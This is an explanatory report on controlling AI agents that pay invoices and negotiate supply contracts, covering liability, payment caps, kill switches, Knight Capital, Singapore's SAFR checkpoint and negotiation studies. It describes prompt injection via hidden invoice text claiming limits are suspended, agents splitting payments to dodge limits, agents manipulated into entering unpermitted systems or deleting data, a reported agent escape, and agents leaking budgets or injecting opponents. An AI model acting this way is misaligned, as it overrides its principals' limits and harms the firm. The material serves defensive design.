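A senior manager could face personal liability even after doing everything properly. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the hypothetical example of a manager who approves a tool that tested well, knowing that it has limits nobody can remove. The tool cuts customers' wait for a decision from a month to two days, and 95% of them get the same result as before. For the other 5%, it fails badly and causes serious harm. The law firm sees strong arguments that the manager isn't personally to blame, but it calls the matter "arguable"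 under the current rules. It also says that fear of personal liability may be discouraging some firms from using AI.

The finance director's position is somewhat different, because the UK regime doesn't cover manufacturers. If she sits on the board, she owes the company a duty of care under company law. Many European countries limit what an employer can recover from an employee for an ordinary mistake. Her job and reputation are probably at greater risk than her savings. The firm should still insure her, and promise in writing not to penalise her for stopping the agent in good faith, even if the alarm proves false.

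Leaving the role empty wouldn't solve Elish's problem either, because the firm could still blame the clerk on duty, who has even less control. Splitting the responsibility is also risky, since each person may assume that another has checked. According to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), 84% of firms in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA had an accountable person for their AI framework, but most split accountability among three or more people or bodies.

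The objection is strong if the officer has only duties, but much weaker if the officer can also block releases and halt agents. An outsider can check for this power by asking when the officer last refused a release, lowered a limit or halted an agent, and what happened to the officer afterwards. If the firm has no examples after two years and a dozen releases, the officer may not have that power in practice.

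### Can one person understand every system?

Many firms know little about the AI they buy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that, in the survey's October 2026 edition, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from outside. The Legal 500 reports that 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and contracts for their most important outside systems. The responsible officer at such a firm may be accountable for a system that nobody there understands.

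The FCA's standard, which is enough understanding to challenge, partly addresses this problem. The finance director can judge an agent by its test results, its logs and what its mandate prevents, much as she can judge an accountant without knowing how the accountant thinks. If the provider won't supply enough evidence for that, she can refuse to release the agent.

This works for one agent with two jobs but not for a bank with hundreds of systems. Large institutions need an officer for each agent or business area, as under the senior managers regime, plus someone who checks that no agent lacks one. The manufacturer can also divide the work, provided it records in writing one owner for each decision. The head of legal approves the contract part of the mandate, the head of IT controls connections, and the finance director signs the release and is accountable for the whole agent.

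Firms have too little experience with agents that make payments on their own to show how well such arrangements work. Only 2% of the firms in the 2026 survey had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin notes that, even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to take actions such as initiating payments or executing trades.

### An incident, hour by hour

Suppose the manufacturer's agent starts work one Tuesday in September with an update that the provider installed overnight. The agent now mistakes some payment reminders for new invoices. It makes 25 payments an hour, averaging €2,500 each, and one in five is a duplicate.

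| Time | What happens | Who decides | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | The agent starts paying | Nobody | Version number in the log |
| 10:00 | A clerk notices a supplier the firm has paid twice; ten duplicates (€25,000) have gone out | The clerk calls the finance director | Time of the call |
| 10:24 | After 12 duplicates (€30,000), she stops both of the agent's jobs | Finance director | Time and reason |
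| 11:00 | IT saves the logs and asks the provider what changed | Head of IT | Copy of the logs, email to the provider |
| 11:30 | A lawyer takes over an open offer on a €150,000 contract | Head of legal | Email to the supplier |
| 12:00 | The bank cancels seven duplicates; the firm asks five suppliers to return €12,500 | Finance director | Bank's confirmation, five letters |
| 13:00 | Staff pay the urgent invoices by hand | Finance director | List of payments |
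| 15:00 | The board and the insurer receive a first report | Finance director | The report |
| 16:30 | The provider offers a corrected version; she won't restart the agent until it passes a test with old reminders | Finance director | Signed refusal |

Without the stop, the agent would have made 40 duplicate payments by 16:00, worth €100,000, the most the board was prepared to lose. The clerk could have halted it at 10:00 but waited 24 minutes to be sure, and another €5,000 went out in that time. The firm should tell its clerks to stop the agent first and ask afterwards.

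She also stops the negotiation job because it runs on the same update, although nobody has found an error in it. The head of legal checks whether the mistake exposed anyone's personal data, finds that it didn't, and records why. The manufacturer has no financial regulator to inform, but a UK bank in the same position would have to consider whether the FCA's extended reporting rules applied.

If someone later asks whether the finance director took reasonable steps, the table will help her, but documents from before that Tuesday will matter more. The main question is why an untested update could reach an agent that pays out €500,000 a day. The FCA recommends that firms consider contractual rights to notice of such changes, according to Mondaq. Suppose she wrote in her June release decision that the provider must give ten days' notice and that IT must keep automatic updates off. If an IT employee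 then switched them on without telling her, she has a good answer, especially if she had checked the setting since June. If the release decision doesn't mention updates, her position is weak, however quickly she acted at 10:24, and weaker still if the provider's notice had been in her inbox since Friday.

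## Controls on agents that make payments or trade

The payments that went wrong in the portal fraud and the September incident all went through the usual channel and were below €10,000, the amount at which somebody had to sign. In October the finance director rewrites the agent's mandate and adds a control at each point where a payment can go wrong, from when the invoice arrives to the bank transfer.

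### One payment, from invoice to settlement

The FSB draft recommends a documented identifier for each agent. In line with this, an agent that receives an emailed invoice for €2,500 of packaging film opens it under its own login. IT can then tell the agent's actions from a clerk's in the logs, and can block the agent without locking out the clerk.

Under the principle of least privilege, the agent's login has only the permissions the task needs. The agent can read invoices, orders and delivery notes, and it can propose payments. It can no longer change supplier records, and it has no access to the bank's password.

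After comparing the invoice with the order, the agent submits a proposal that states the payee, account number, amount and order number. The language model has no further role. A runtime checkpoint, an ordinary program outside the model, compares the proposal with the mandate before anything else happens.

| Mandate entry | Setting from October |
|---|---|
| Acts for | Accounts department |
| May pay | Approved suppliers, up to the unpaid balance of an open order |
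| Without a signature | Up to €10,000 per payment and €600,000 in any 24 hours |
| With one signature | €10,000 to €50,000, or anything beyond the 24-hour total |
| With two signatures | Above €50,000, and the first payment to any new account |
| Ends | 31 December |

The list of approved suppliers is useful only if the agent can't change it. If the agent could, the checkpoint would have passed the payments in the portal fraud. Now a purchasing clerk enters each change of bank details, and a colleague confirms it by calling the number in the signed contract.

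The bank can add another check. Since October 2025, EU law has required banks in the euro area to tell payers whether the payee's name matches the account number. The payer can ignore the warning, and businesses that send payments in batches can opt out of the check. The manufacturer should not opt out, and its checkpoint should stop a payment if the name doesn't match.

Checking each proposed payment against the balance left on the order catches duplicates. If the agent mistakes a reminder for a new invoice, the order has nothing left to pay, so the checkpoint rejects the proposal. This check would have stopped all 12 duplicates in September.

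The manufacturer uses dual authorisation for its largest payments, so two people must approve each one. The agent's proposal doesn't count as an approval. Each approval covers one exact payee, account and amount, and lapses if any of them changes. These rules don't ensure that the two people read what they sign.

A separate payment service holds the bank credentials and sends only payments that have passed the checkpoint, so the agent can propose payments but can't execute them. The FSB draft goes further and suggests requiring a person to carry out the payment, which seems a sensible default for a bank's agent that handles customers' money. At the manufacturer, software sends the small payments, because a clerk who spent a minute on each of the day's 200 payments would need more than three hours.

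The checkpoint records every proposal and decision in a log the agent can't edit, and a clerk compares the log with the bank statement in the evening. The FSB draft suggests also recording the agent's reasoning at each decision point, the tools and data it used, and how it interpreted success. The reasoning can help staff reconstruct an error, but the tool calls and data are better evidence because a language model's explanation may not match what produced the decision.

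The kill switch revokes the agent's login, empties the queue of payments and sends the bank a request to withdraw any transfer not yet executed. It must work even when the agent or the provider's servers don't respond. The FSB draft also describes gradual versions, so the manufacturer adds a setting that sends every proposal to a clerk instead of halting the work. Neither control can recall money that has arrived. Euro instant payments reach the payee within ten seconds, so the manufacturer lets the agent use only ordinary transfers.

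### What a daily cap saves, and what it costs

Before October the manufacturer limited each payment to €10,000 but did not limit the number of payments. An agent could make 1,000 payments of €10,000, or €10 million in total, without anyone's signature. At one payment a second, this would take less than 17 minutes. With €3 million in the account, the money would run out after five minutes.

A cap of €600,000 a day is 20% above the usual €500,000 and stops the same agent after 60 payments. The cap should cover any 24-hour period rather than a calendar day, because otherwise the agent could send €600,000 shortly before midnight and again shortly after. The manufacturer can also pay the agent's invoices from a separate account that has no overdraft and put €600,000 into it each morning. The account balance then limits the loss even if the checkpoint fails.

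€600,000 is still six times what the board is prepared to lose. The approved list reduces the likely loss, since most suppliers will return money they weren't owed. To get the worst case below €100,000, the manufacturer could cap payments at €75,000 an hour, or €600,000 over an eight-hour day, and have a clerk check each hour's payments before releasing the next hour's allowance. Alternatively, it could hold the day's payments in a queue and do the evening check before sending them to the bank. The queue is cheaper, and few suppliers on 30-day terms would mind waiting a few more hours, but the manufacturer could still lose the full amount of any wrong payments the clerk misses.

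The cap delays payments on busy days. Suppose that €425,000 falls due on each of 16 ordinary days and €800,000 on each of the last four days of the month, which adds up to the usual €10 million. On each busy day, €200,000 (about 80 invoices) goes over the cap. If nobody acts, the backlog reaches €800,000 after four days and takes five ordinary days to clear.

| Response | Approximate monthly cost |
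|---|---|
| Let the surplus wait | At least €12,800, if every late supplier claims the €40 that EU late-payment law allows, plus interest |
| Have a clerk approve the surplus, at three minutes an invoice | 16 hours, or €640 at €40 an hour |
| Raise the cap to €800,000 on those four days | No direct cost, but €200,000 more at risk each day |
| Pay some invoices about a week early | Less than €500 in lost interest, at 3% a year |

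Paying invoices early is the cheapest option that doesn't put more money at risk, but it works only for invoices that arrive well before they are due. A clerk can approve the rest. Raising the cap costs nothing in a normal month, but a firm that raises it every time it blocks a payment will soon have a cap too high to be useful.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US brokerage, nearly went bankrupt in 2012 because its limits weren't connected to the software that sent its orders. In late July it made a mistake while installing new code in its router, the program that passed orders to the exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), some orders then triggered an old, defective function that couldn't detect when an order had been filled. In the first 45 minutes of trading on 1 August, the router sent more than 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second,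 while trying to fill 212.

Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more of 80 stocks than it had sold, and sold about $3.15 billion more of 74 others than it had bought, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. Knight lost more than $460 million on those positions, or roughly $10 million for every minute the fault lasted. A group of investors rescued the firm, which later merged with Getco, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

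Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* describes 97 automated emails about the router that went to a group of Knight employees and identified an error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them. Knight's risk-monitoring tool had no link to order entry, so orders didn't stop when the firm passed its preset capital thresholds, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a nominal limit of $2 million. Knight kept sending orders while its technicians looked for the fault.

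A mandate that exists only as a signed document would protect the manufacturer about as well as that $2 million limit protected Knight.

### The trading rules as a model

The SEC fined Knight $12 million under Rule 15c3-5, which it had adopted in 2010. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million* notes that this was the first enforcement action under the rule, which binds brokers and dealers with access to US markets. In the EU, investment firms that use algorithms to trade have had to follow a regulation known as RTS 6 since 2018. An AI agent that chooses and places orders with little human involvement would come under the same rules as any other trading algorithm. Neither rule applies to a manufacturer's invoices, but most of the controls they require have an equivalent for invoices.

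| Trading control | Source | Equivalent for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total credit or capital threshold, set in advance | Rule 15c3-5 | €600,000 in any 24 hours |
| Rejection of orders of the wrong size or price, or that look like duplicates | Rule 15c3-5 | €10,000 limit, check against the order balance |
| Controls under the broker's own direct and exclusive control | Rule 15c3-5 | The software company can't change the limits |
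| Automatic stop after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person restarts the system | RTS 6 | Stop at 50 payments in an hour, twice the usual pace |
| Kill function that cancels unexecuted orders | RTS 6 | Kill switch that empties the payment queue |
| Real-time alerts within five seconds | RTS 6 | Message to the clerk on duty when the checkpoint blocks a payment |

The rules also require yearly reviews. Knight's failure involved both financial controls from Rule 15c3-5 in the table, since NYU Law's record of the case lists the clauses on capital thresholds and erroneous orders among the alleged violations.

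The law firm WilmerHale writes in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that one lesson of the case is that firms need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. For the payment agent, rejected proposals are a useful sign of such behaviour. If the checkpoint rejects five in an hour, it should stop the agent and call the finance director, even though no money has left.

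### Where the comparison with trading algorithms fails

An order to buy shares consists of a few fields, such as the stock, price and quantity, and a program can reject the order if its price is too far from the market price. There is no equivalent benchmark for checking whether an invoice is genuine. A payment can have the right amount, account and order number and still be for goods that never arrived, so numerical limits catch most trading errors but fewer payment errors.

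An agent can also look for a way around its limits, which a conventional trading algorithm can't do. If the checkpoint holds a payment of €14,000 for a signature, the agent may split it into two payments of €7,000 because that gets the invoice paid. The checkpoint should therefore add up payments to each supplier over several days. The FSB's draft advised firms to treat agents as "synthetic employees", but the final guidance dropped this. According to CNA, the FSB now warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. CNA also mentions a much more serious incident from July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

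Conventional algorithms change when someone installs new code, as Knight did, but an agent's behaviour can change without new code. The FSB's final report, as quoted by PYMNTS, mentions new prompts as one cause, and a clerk can write a new prompt in a minute. Replaying old cases is also a less informative test for agents, because a language model may respond differently to the same invoice the second time.

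Payments are easier to control than trades in that the manufacturer's agent makes only 25 an hour, so a person has time to review the unusual ones. But money sent to a fraudster may be impossible to recover, whereas Knight could sell the shares it didn't want.

Limits at one firm also do little about the combined effect of many agents. Chia Der Jiun, the managing director of MAS, raised this problem in an October 2026 speech, reported in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026). Customers' agents may move money faster and for smaller differences in return, which makes it harder for financial institutions to manage their liquidity and collateral, even if every transfer is within its owner's mandate.

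### An invoice with hidden instructions

The most important difference from a trading algorithm is that an agent reads text written by strangers. A language model receives both its instructions and the invoice as text, and can't reliably distinguish the two. Prompt injection exploits this. For example, an invoice might contain text, invisible to a clerk, claiming that the manufacturer has suspended its payment limits and that the supplier has a new bank account.

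If the €10,000 limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the model must choose between it and the attacker's conflicting instruction. It will probably follow the right one, but an attacker who fails can easily try again with another invoice, and the manufacturer processes 4,000 of them a month. Providers train their models to resist such attacks, and testers can measure how well this works, but neither training nor testing guarantees that the agent will stay within the limit.

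The checkpoint rejects the proposed payment because the account isn't on the approved list. It doesn't process the invoice, and it rejects the payment even if the model is operating as if the limits no longer apply.

Other hidden instructions would run into other controls:

- Least privilege stops an instruction to change a supplier's bank details, because the agent's login doesn't allow it.
- The order balance stops an approved but dishonest supplier from collecting €9,500 for goods nobody ordered.
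- None of the payment controls stops an instruction to email one supplier's prices to another. The manufacturer needs a separate limit on whom the agent may write to and what it may attach.

Controls on payments alone would have missed two problems found in a test of AI agents at a large life insurer. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB's final report describes how testers could manipulate the insurer's agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent also tried to delete data files.

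A checkpoint can have faults too, but it compares numbers and names with a list, so IT staff can test it at every limit and get the same answer each time, which they can't do with a model that reads free text. Its remaining weakness is that it will enforce the wrong rule if the agent, or anyone who can influence the agent, alters the approved list or the orders.

### SAFR and the FSB's suggestions

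The most detailed public design for such a checkpoint is Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and a group of financial institutions and technology companies published in a white paper on 3 July 2026. The checkpoint sits between an agent's decision and the system that would carry it out.

Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components. Agent identity ties each proposed action to a registered agent. A controls repository holds the rules, which may come from the law, company policy, a product's terms or the user's mandate. The disposition engine compares the action with those rules and assigns it one of four outcomes. An audit log records each decision in a way that makes any alteration detectable. The components share a record called the governance envelope,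 which contains the agent's intended action, its reasons and the supporting evidence.

| SAFR outcome | Example at the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Auto-execute | €2,500 for packaging film, with a known account and an open order |
| Observe: carry out the action but flag it | A supplier's third invoice in a week |
| Escalate to a person | €14,000 for a machine part |
| Deny | Any account that isn't on the approved list |

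"Observe" suits actions that staff can undo. For a payment to a suspicious account, a flag in the log arrives too late.

Companies can build SAFR in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. In the native version, the agent produces the governance record before each action. In the gateway version, separate software intercepts the agent's commands to other systems. The gateway seems safer for an agent from an outside supplier, since it doesn't depend on the agent to report its actions in advance. The gateway may have less information about the agent's reasons, but an amount and an account number are enough to apply most payment rules.

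Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) lists three use cases. In payments and treasury operations, agents carry out routine transactions within set mandates. In wealth management, they review documents and write structured assessments that speed up compliance checks. In client engagement, they prepare insights and draft material within approved content limits. Only the first is close to what the manufacturer does. The paper's examples, from companies including Mastercard, Visa, Ant International and Manulife, are evidence that large firms can build such a checkpoint, but they don't establish how many losses it prevents.

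SAFR isn't binding. It is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and doesn't anticipate either (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper* nevertheless advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because earlier voluntary frameworks from MAS became supervisory expectations. That forecast is reasonable because MAS plans to consult on guidance for agents in 2027. An open-source version has been available since at least October, so a company outside finance can try the design without joining the group.

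The FSB's suggestions are also voluntary, and less technical. For agents that execute transactions, especially with customers' funds, its June draft names three controls:

- human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value
- restricted access to payment systems, with a person carrying out the payment
- an audit trail of the agent's transactions

More generally, the draft suggests defining which actions an agent may never take and which need approval, including any step outside its original task. It also suggests that firms restrict an agent's contact with outside systems and other agents until they are confident it is safe, and watch for "scope creep", such as an invoice agent that starts querying customer records. According to CNA, the final version adds that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval. By that standard, an amount alone is a weak trigger, and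 the manufacturer's second signature for a new account is better because the risk there has little to do with the sum.

### Proving that the customer authorised the purchase

A company's checkpoint protects the company, but the bank or shop on the other side of a transaction still can't tell whether an agent has its owner's permission. Card networks and technology companies have begun to record that permission, mainly for consumer purchases. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in 2025, gives an agent a substitute card number tied to that agent and to the customer's permissions. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, also from 2025, lets a shop verify an agent's digital signature.

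Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the most about what the customer wanted. In the version Google published in September 2025, the customer signs a digital mandate that either approves a specific basket at a specific price or allows the agent to make a later purchase under conditions such as a maximum price. If a dispute follows, the signed mandate is evidence of what the customer allowed. It is much weaker evidence about whether the agent chose well, because an agent told to buy "a warm coat under €200" can stay within the mandate and still buy a bad coat.

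At the Singapore FinTech Festival on 19 November 2026, Chia said that many financial institutions had yet to set terms or channels for agents. The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* reports that he advised consumers not to share their logins with agents, because too few safeguards exist to ensure that agents act safely and follow their users' instructions. MAS will develop a "know your agent" protocol that lets a bank identify an agent, whom it represents and what its mandate allows.

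MAS also plans a trial of agents that manage companies' cash. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments* explains that the company would set the mandate, while the bank would set the controls and decide on what terms to accept each instruction. This would suit the manufacturer better than the card schemes, because the bank could refuse a payment that the manufacturer's own checkpoint had wrongly approved. Until its bank offers something similar, the manufacturer can ask for a daily limit on the agent's account.

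In the UK, the FCA published guidance on agents in November 2026. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) describes its main concern as agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Firms that offer them must work out which of those activities need the regulator's permission. A product that doesn't need permission at launch may need it later, as its abilities grow.

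### Who bears the loss

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A consumer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it after fraud or gross negligence. Businesses have less protection, because their contract with the bank can change several of these rules, including who has to prove what.

Much therefore depends on whether a payment counts as authorised. Under the directive, a payment is authorised if the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank, regardless of whether the payer's software made a good decision. For the manufacturer, this test probably leads to the following results, though courts have had little opportunity to rule on agents.

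| What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief steals the payment service's bank credentials and uses them | The bank, unless the contract says otherwise or the manufacturer was grossly negligent |
| The agent pays a forged invoice through the usual channel | The manufacturer |
| The agent exceeds a mandate that the bank has never seen | The manufacturer |
| The bank executes a payment above a limit it had agreed to enforce | The bank |
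| The bank warns that name and account don't match, and the manufacturer pays anyway | The manufacturer |

International guidance does little to fill the gap. In his November speech, Chia asked who bears responsibility when an agent exceeds its instructions, but did not answer. In its response to the FSB's consultation, Foveal Risk Advisory objected that the draft treats human oversight purely as an internal matter and doesn't address what happens to a consumer's payment rights. It recommended that institutions keep enough records to reconstruct what the consumer authorised. Such records would help settle individual disputes, but lawmakers would still have to decide who pays when the records show that the agent misunderstood.

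The manufacturer probably has no claim against its bank for the €7,500 lost in the portal fraud. It can pursue the fraudster, ask its insurer, or try to recover the money from the supplier whose portal account was broken into. It could also claim against the software company, but software contracts usually cap the company's liability, and the company would reply that the manufacturer connected the portal itself.

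## Controls on agents that negotiate and conclude contracts

The manufacturer's agent also negotiates supply contracts, which the payment controls don't cover. A single email from the agent can commit the company, and months may pass before any money moves. In November the head of legal writes the part of the agent's mandate that covers contracts. She starts by working out which of the agent's messages the company has to honour.

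### When an agent's words bind the company

The law generally treats an AI agent as a tool, so whatever it offers or accepts counts as an offer or acceptance by the company using it. In the United States, the main source of this rule is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model text that binds only in states that enact it. Every state except New York has done so, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two companies' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", as worded in West Virginia's version, *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*. An agent can also form a contract with a person.

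Section 10 of UETA, which covers errors, mainly protects people who deal with someone else's system. Suppose a supplier's sales manager types €15,000 instead of €150,000 and the manufacturer's agent gives her no chance to correct it. She can undo the mistake if she reports it promptly, takes reasonable steps to return what she received, and hasn't benefited from it. A company whose own agent makes the mistake has no such right and must rely on the ordinary law of mistake. The company can improve its position by agreeing with the supplier on a procedure for catching errors, such as confirming price and quantity in a separate message. If only one side follows the procedure, that side can undo an error that the other would have caught by following it too.

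UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's commission on international trade law, takes a similar approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. The parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they don't, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The model law is not binding until a country enacts it. The Commonwealth has drafted its own model law to help member states adopt this and other recent UNCITRAL texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

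Countries can add an optional rule on unexpected actions, which would stop the supplier from relying on something the agent did if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the manufacturer did not expect it. Both conditions would probably hold if the agent agreed to pay €1.5 million for a €150,000 contract. If it paid 2% too much, the supplier would have no reason to suspect an error. UNCITRAL's guide says the rule also covers interference by third parties, so it might help a company whose agent has fallen for a prompt injection.

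Apparent authority is a separate risk. If a company leads others to believe that someone may act for it, it has to honour what that person agrees to, even if they exceeded their instructions. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so this doctrine may not apply to it directly, and UNCITRAL left the law of agency as it was. But a court would probably still ask what the manufacturer had led the supplier to believe. If the manufacturer has honoured five deals that the agent made with the supplier by email, the supplier has good reason to trust the sixth, and a mandate the supplier has never seen will not help the manufacturer much.

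### Two early cases

The best-known judgment on mistakes by trading software is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program placed most of the standing orders there. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, which then stopped placing orders. The exchange began closing the positions of two customers who had borrowed from it, and bought ether for them at the best price on offer. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it found too few other orders. The customers paid 3,092 bitcoin in total, at roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. Quoine cancelled the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

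The majority held that Quoine had no right to cancel the trades. Since no person had agreed to the individual trades, the judges looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. The contracts could have failed if he had known that nobody would accept his price except by mistake, and had set out to exploit that. He had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority also found that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about the terms of the contracts.

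One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. According to Singapore Law Review's *Algorithmic Contracts*, he would have set a contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong.

The majority in *Quoine* based its reasoning on deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. A language model may produce different outputs from the same input, and nobody programs its individual offers. A court might look instead at the instructions the company wrote and at what its staff knew while the agent was running, but *Quoine* doesn't settle this. The majority also left open whether a mistaken assumption, rather than a mistake about a term, could ever justify relief under the more flexible rules of equity.

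*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's small-claims Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns factual statements by an automated system. In November 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. According to another page on the site, the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

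Moffatt won because Air Canada had been careless about the accuracy of its information, a wrong known as negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal didn't decide whether a chatbot's promise can become a term of a contract. It also didn't decide whether a disclaimer would have protected the airline, because Air Canada relied on its contract conditions but didn't give the tribunal a copy. Small-claims decisions don't bind other courts, but the reasoning applies easily to an agent that tells a supplier "we expect to double our orders next year".

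### How agents bargain with each other

Experiments suggest that weaker models break the limits in their instructions more often than the best models do. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. The researchers told each buyer agent never to exceed its budget, but the share of cases in which it did ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. All of the breaches occurred when the budget was below the retail price.

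Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested newer models in 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract in which only the buyer knew what demand would be. The cheapest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the flagships. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval steps and cost checks that a company would normally add, so a system with those controls should do better. But a company that buys an agent may not know which tier it runs on, or whether the provider will later switch to a cheaper model.

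Telling a buyer agent how much it may spend can raise the price it pays, even if it stays within the limit. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price below the budget instead of pressing for a lower one. The average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budget levels with the best and worst results.

The tone of an agent's instructions also matters. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people write instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents then met in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a rental and a job offer. (A later version of the study covers 182,812, according to Liang and Xu.) Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but got less out of each one, while agents with more dominant instructions got more. A company that judges its agent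 by the number of deals closed may therefore be rewarding it for accepting worse terms.

Some agents also reveal their limits. Zhu and colleagues told buyer agents not to disclose their budgets unless necessary, but many did so when the seller asked, and some then paid more than the retail price. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, the agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal their positions, then answered any worse offer with "how am I supposed to do that?" Its opponents' ratings of the negotiation were among the worst 4%. The person who wrote its instructions worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations, so the manufacturer should assume that some suppliers know the technique.

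An attacker may be able to get confidential information from an agent just by asking for it. In one test from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an agent is selling a used car for $15,000 with a secret minimum of $12,000, and the buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the agent would accept.

Companies with different agents can get very unequal results. Zhu and colleagues found that, against a strong seller, buyers using weaker models paid about 2% more than a strong buyer did. Sellers using weaker models earned 9.5% less on average. Liang and Xu found that a model's maker could matter more than its general ability. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, the buyer got 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's flagship was the weakest seller against other companies' flagships. These figures will change with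 new versions, so the manufacturer should test its own agent as a buyer against several different models rather than use them to choose a supplier of agents.

People represented by a weaker negotiating agent may not notice their disadvantage. In *Project Deal*, a one-week experiment at Anthropic, agents traded employees' belongings on behalf of 69 participants and closed 186 deals worth over $4,000. VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that people represented by the stronger model, Opus, completed about two more deals on average than those represented by the smaller Haiku. The article warns that people with a weaker agent may still feel that their deal was fair. If so, a lack of complaints from the purchasing department is poor evidence that the agent bargains well.

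Agents that choose between suppliers can fail before the bargaining starts. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study how agents search, negotiate and buy. The agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave sellers who responded quickly a large advantage over sellers with better offers. A simple remedy is to have software hold all the bids until the deadline and pass them to the agent together, in random order.

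### The negotiation mandate

The head of legal and the purchasing manager write a mandate for each type of contract. The table shows the one for adhesive, which cost €150,000 last year.

| Mandate entry | Setting |
|---|---|
| Opening offer | €145,000 |
| Limit the agent knows | €152,000 |
| True limit, stored where the agent can't read it | €156,000, which only the purchasing manager can release |
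| Terms it may trade | Delivery dates, volume, payment within 30 to 60 days |
| Clauses it may use | Numbered clauses from the approved library |
| Clauses it may never accept | Unlimited liability, exclusivity, loss of the right to cancel |
| Rounds | Ten, then a person takes over |
| Signature | Purchasing manager, plus the head of legal for any change to standard wording |

The agent fills in a form with the price, quantity, dates and clause numbers. The runtime checkpoint compares the form with the mandate before the offer leaves the company. The agent can send a friendly message with the form, but the message states that only the form counts as an offer. A second check scans the message for prices and promises.

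Removing free text altogether would be simpler, but it can change which side gets the better deal. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% in negotiations between two copies of GPT-5-mini, while outcomes for some of Google's models shifted in the seller's favour. The manufacturer should test both versions before choosing one.

#### Keeping the limit secret

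*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, instructs the buyer never to reveal the highest price it would pay. That instruction is useful, but an agent can't reveal a number it doesn't know. If the manufacturer gives the agent a limit of €152,000 instead of its real maximum of €156,000, a supplier that extracts the limit and refuses to go lower gets only €152,000. The lower limit should also make the agent bargain harder, if Zhu and colleagues' result holds. But tight budgets led to more breaches in their experiment, so the checkpoint has to enforce the limit from outside the model.

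The checkpoint can also leak the true limit. Suppose that limit lies between €145,000 and €165,000, and the agent may ask whether a price is acceptable. Each yes or no can halve the range, so six questions narrow it to about €300. The checkpoint should therefore check prices only against the lower limit and send any higher price to the purchasing manager.

Deadlines need the same protection. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the level of patience set in each side's instructions affected the division of the gains far more than any other variable tested. Both sides knew these settings. A clerk who adds "we need this signed by Friday" to the agent's instructions may therefore cost the company more than a poor choice of model would, especially if the agent repeats the deadline to the supplier.

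#### The clause library

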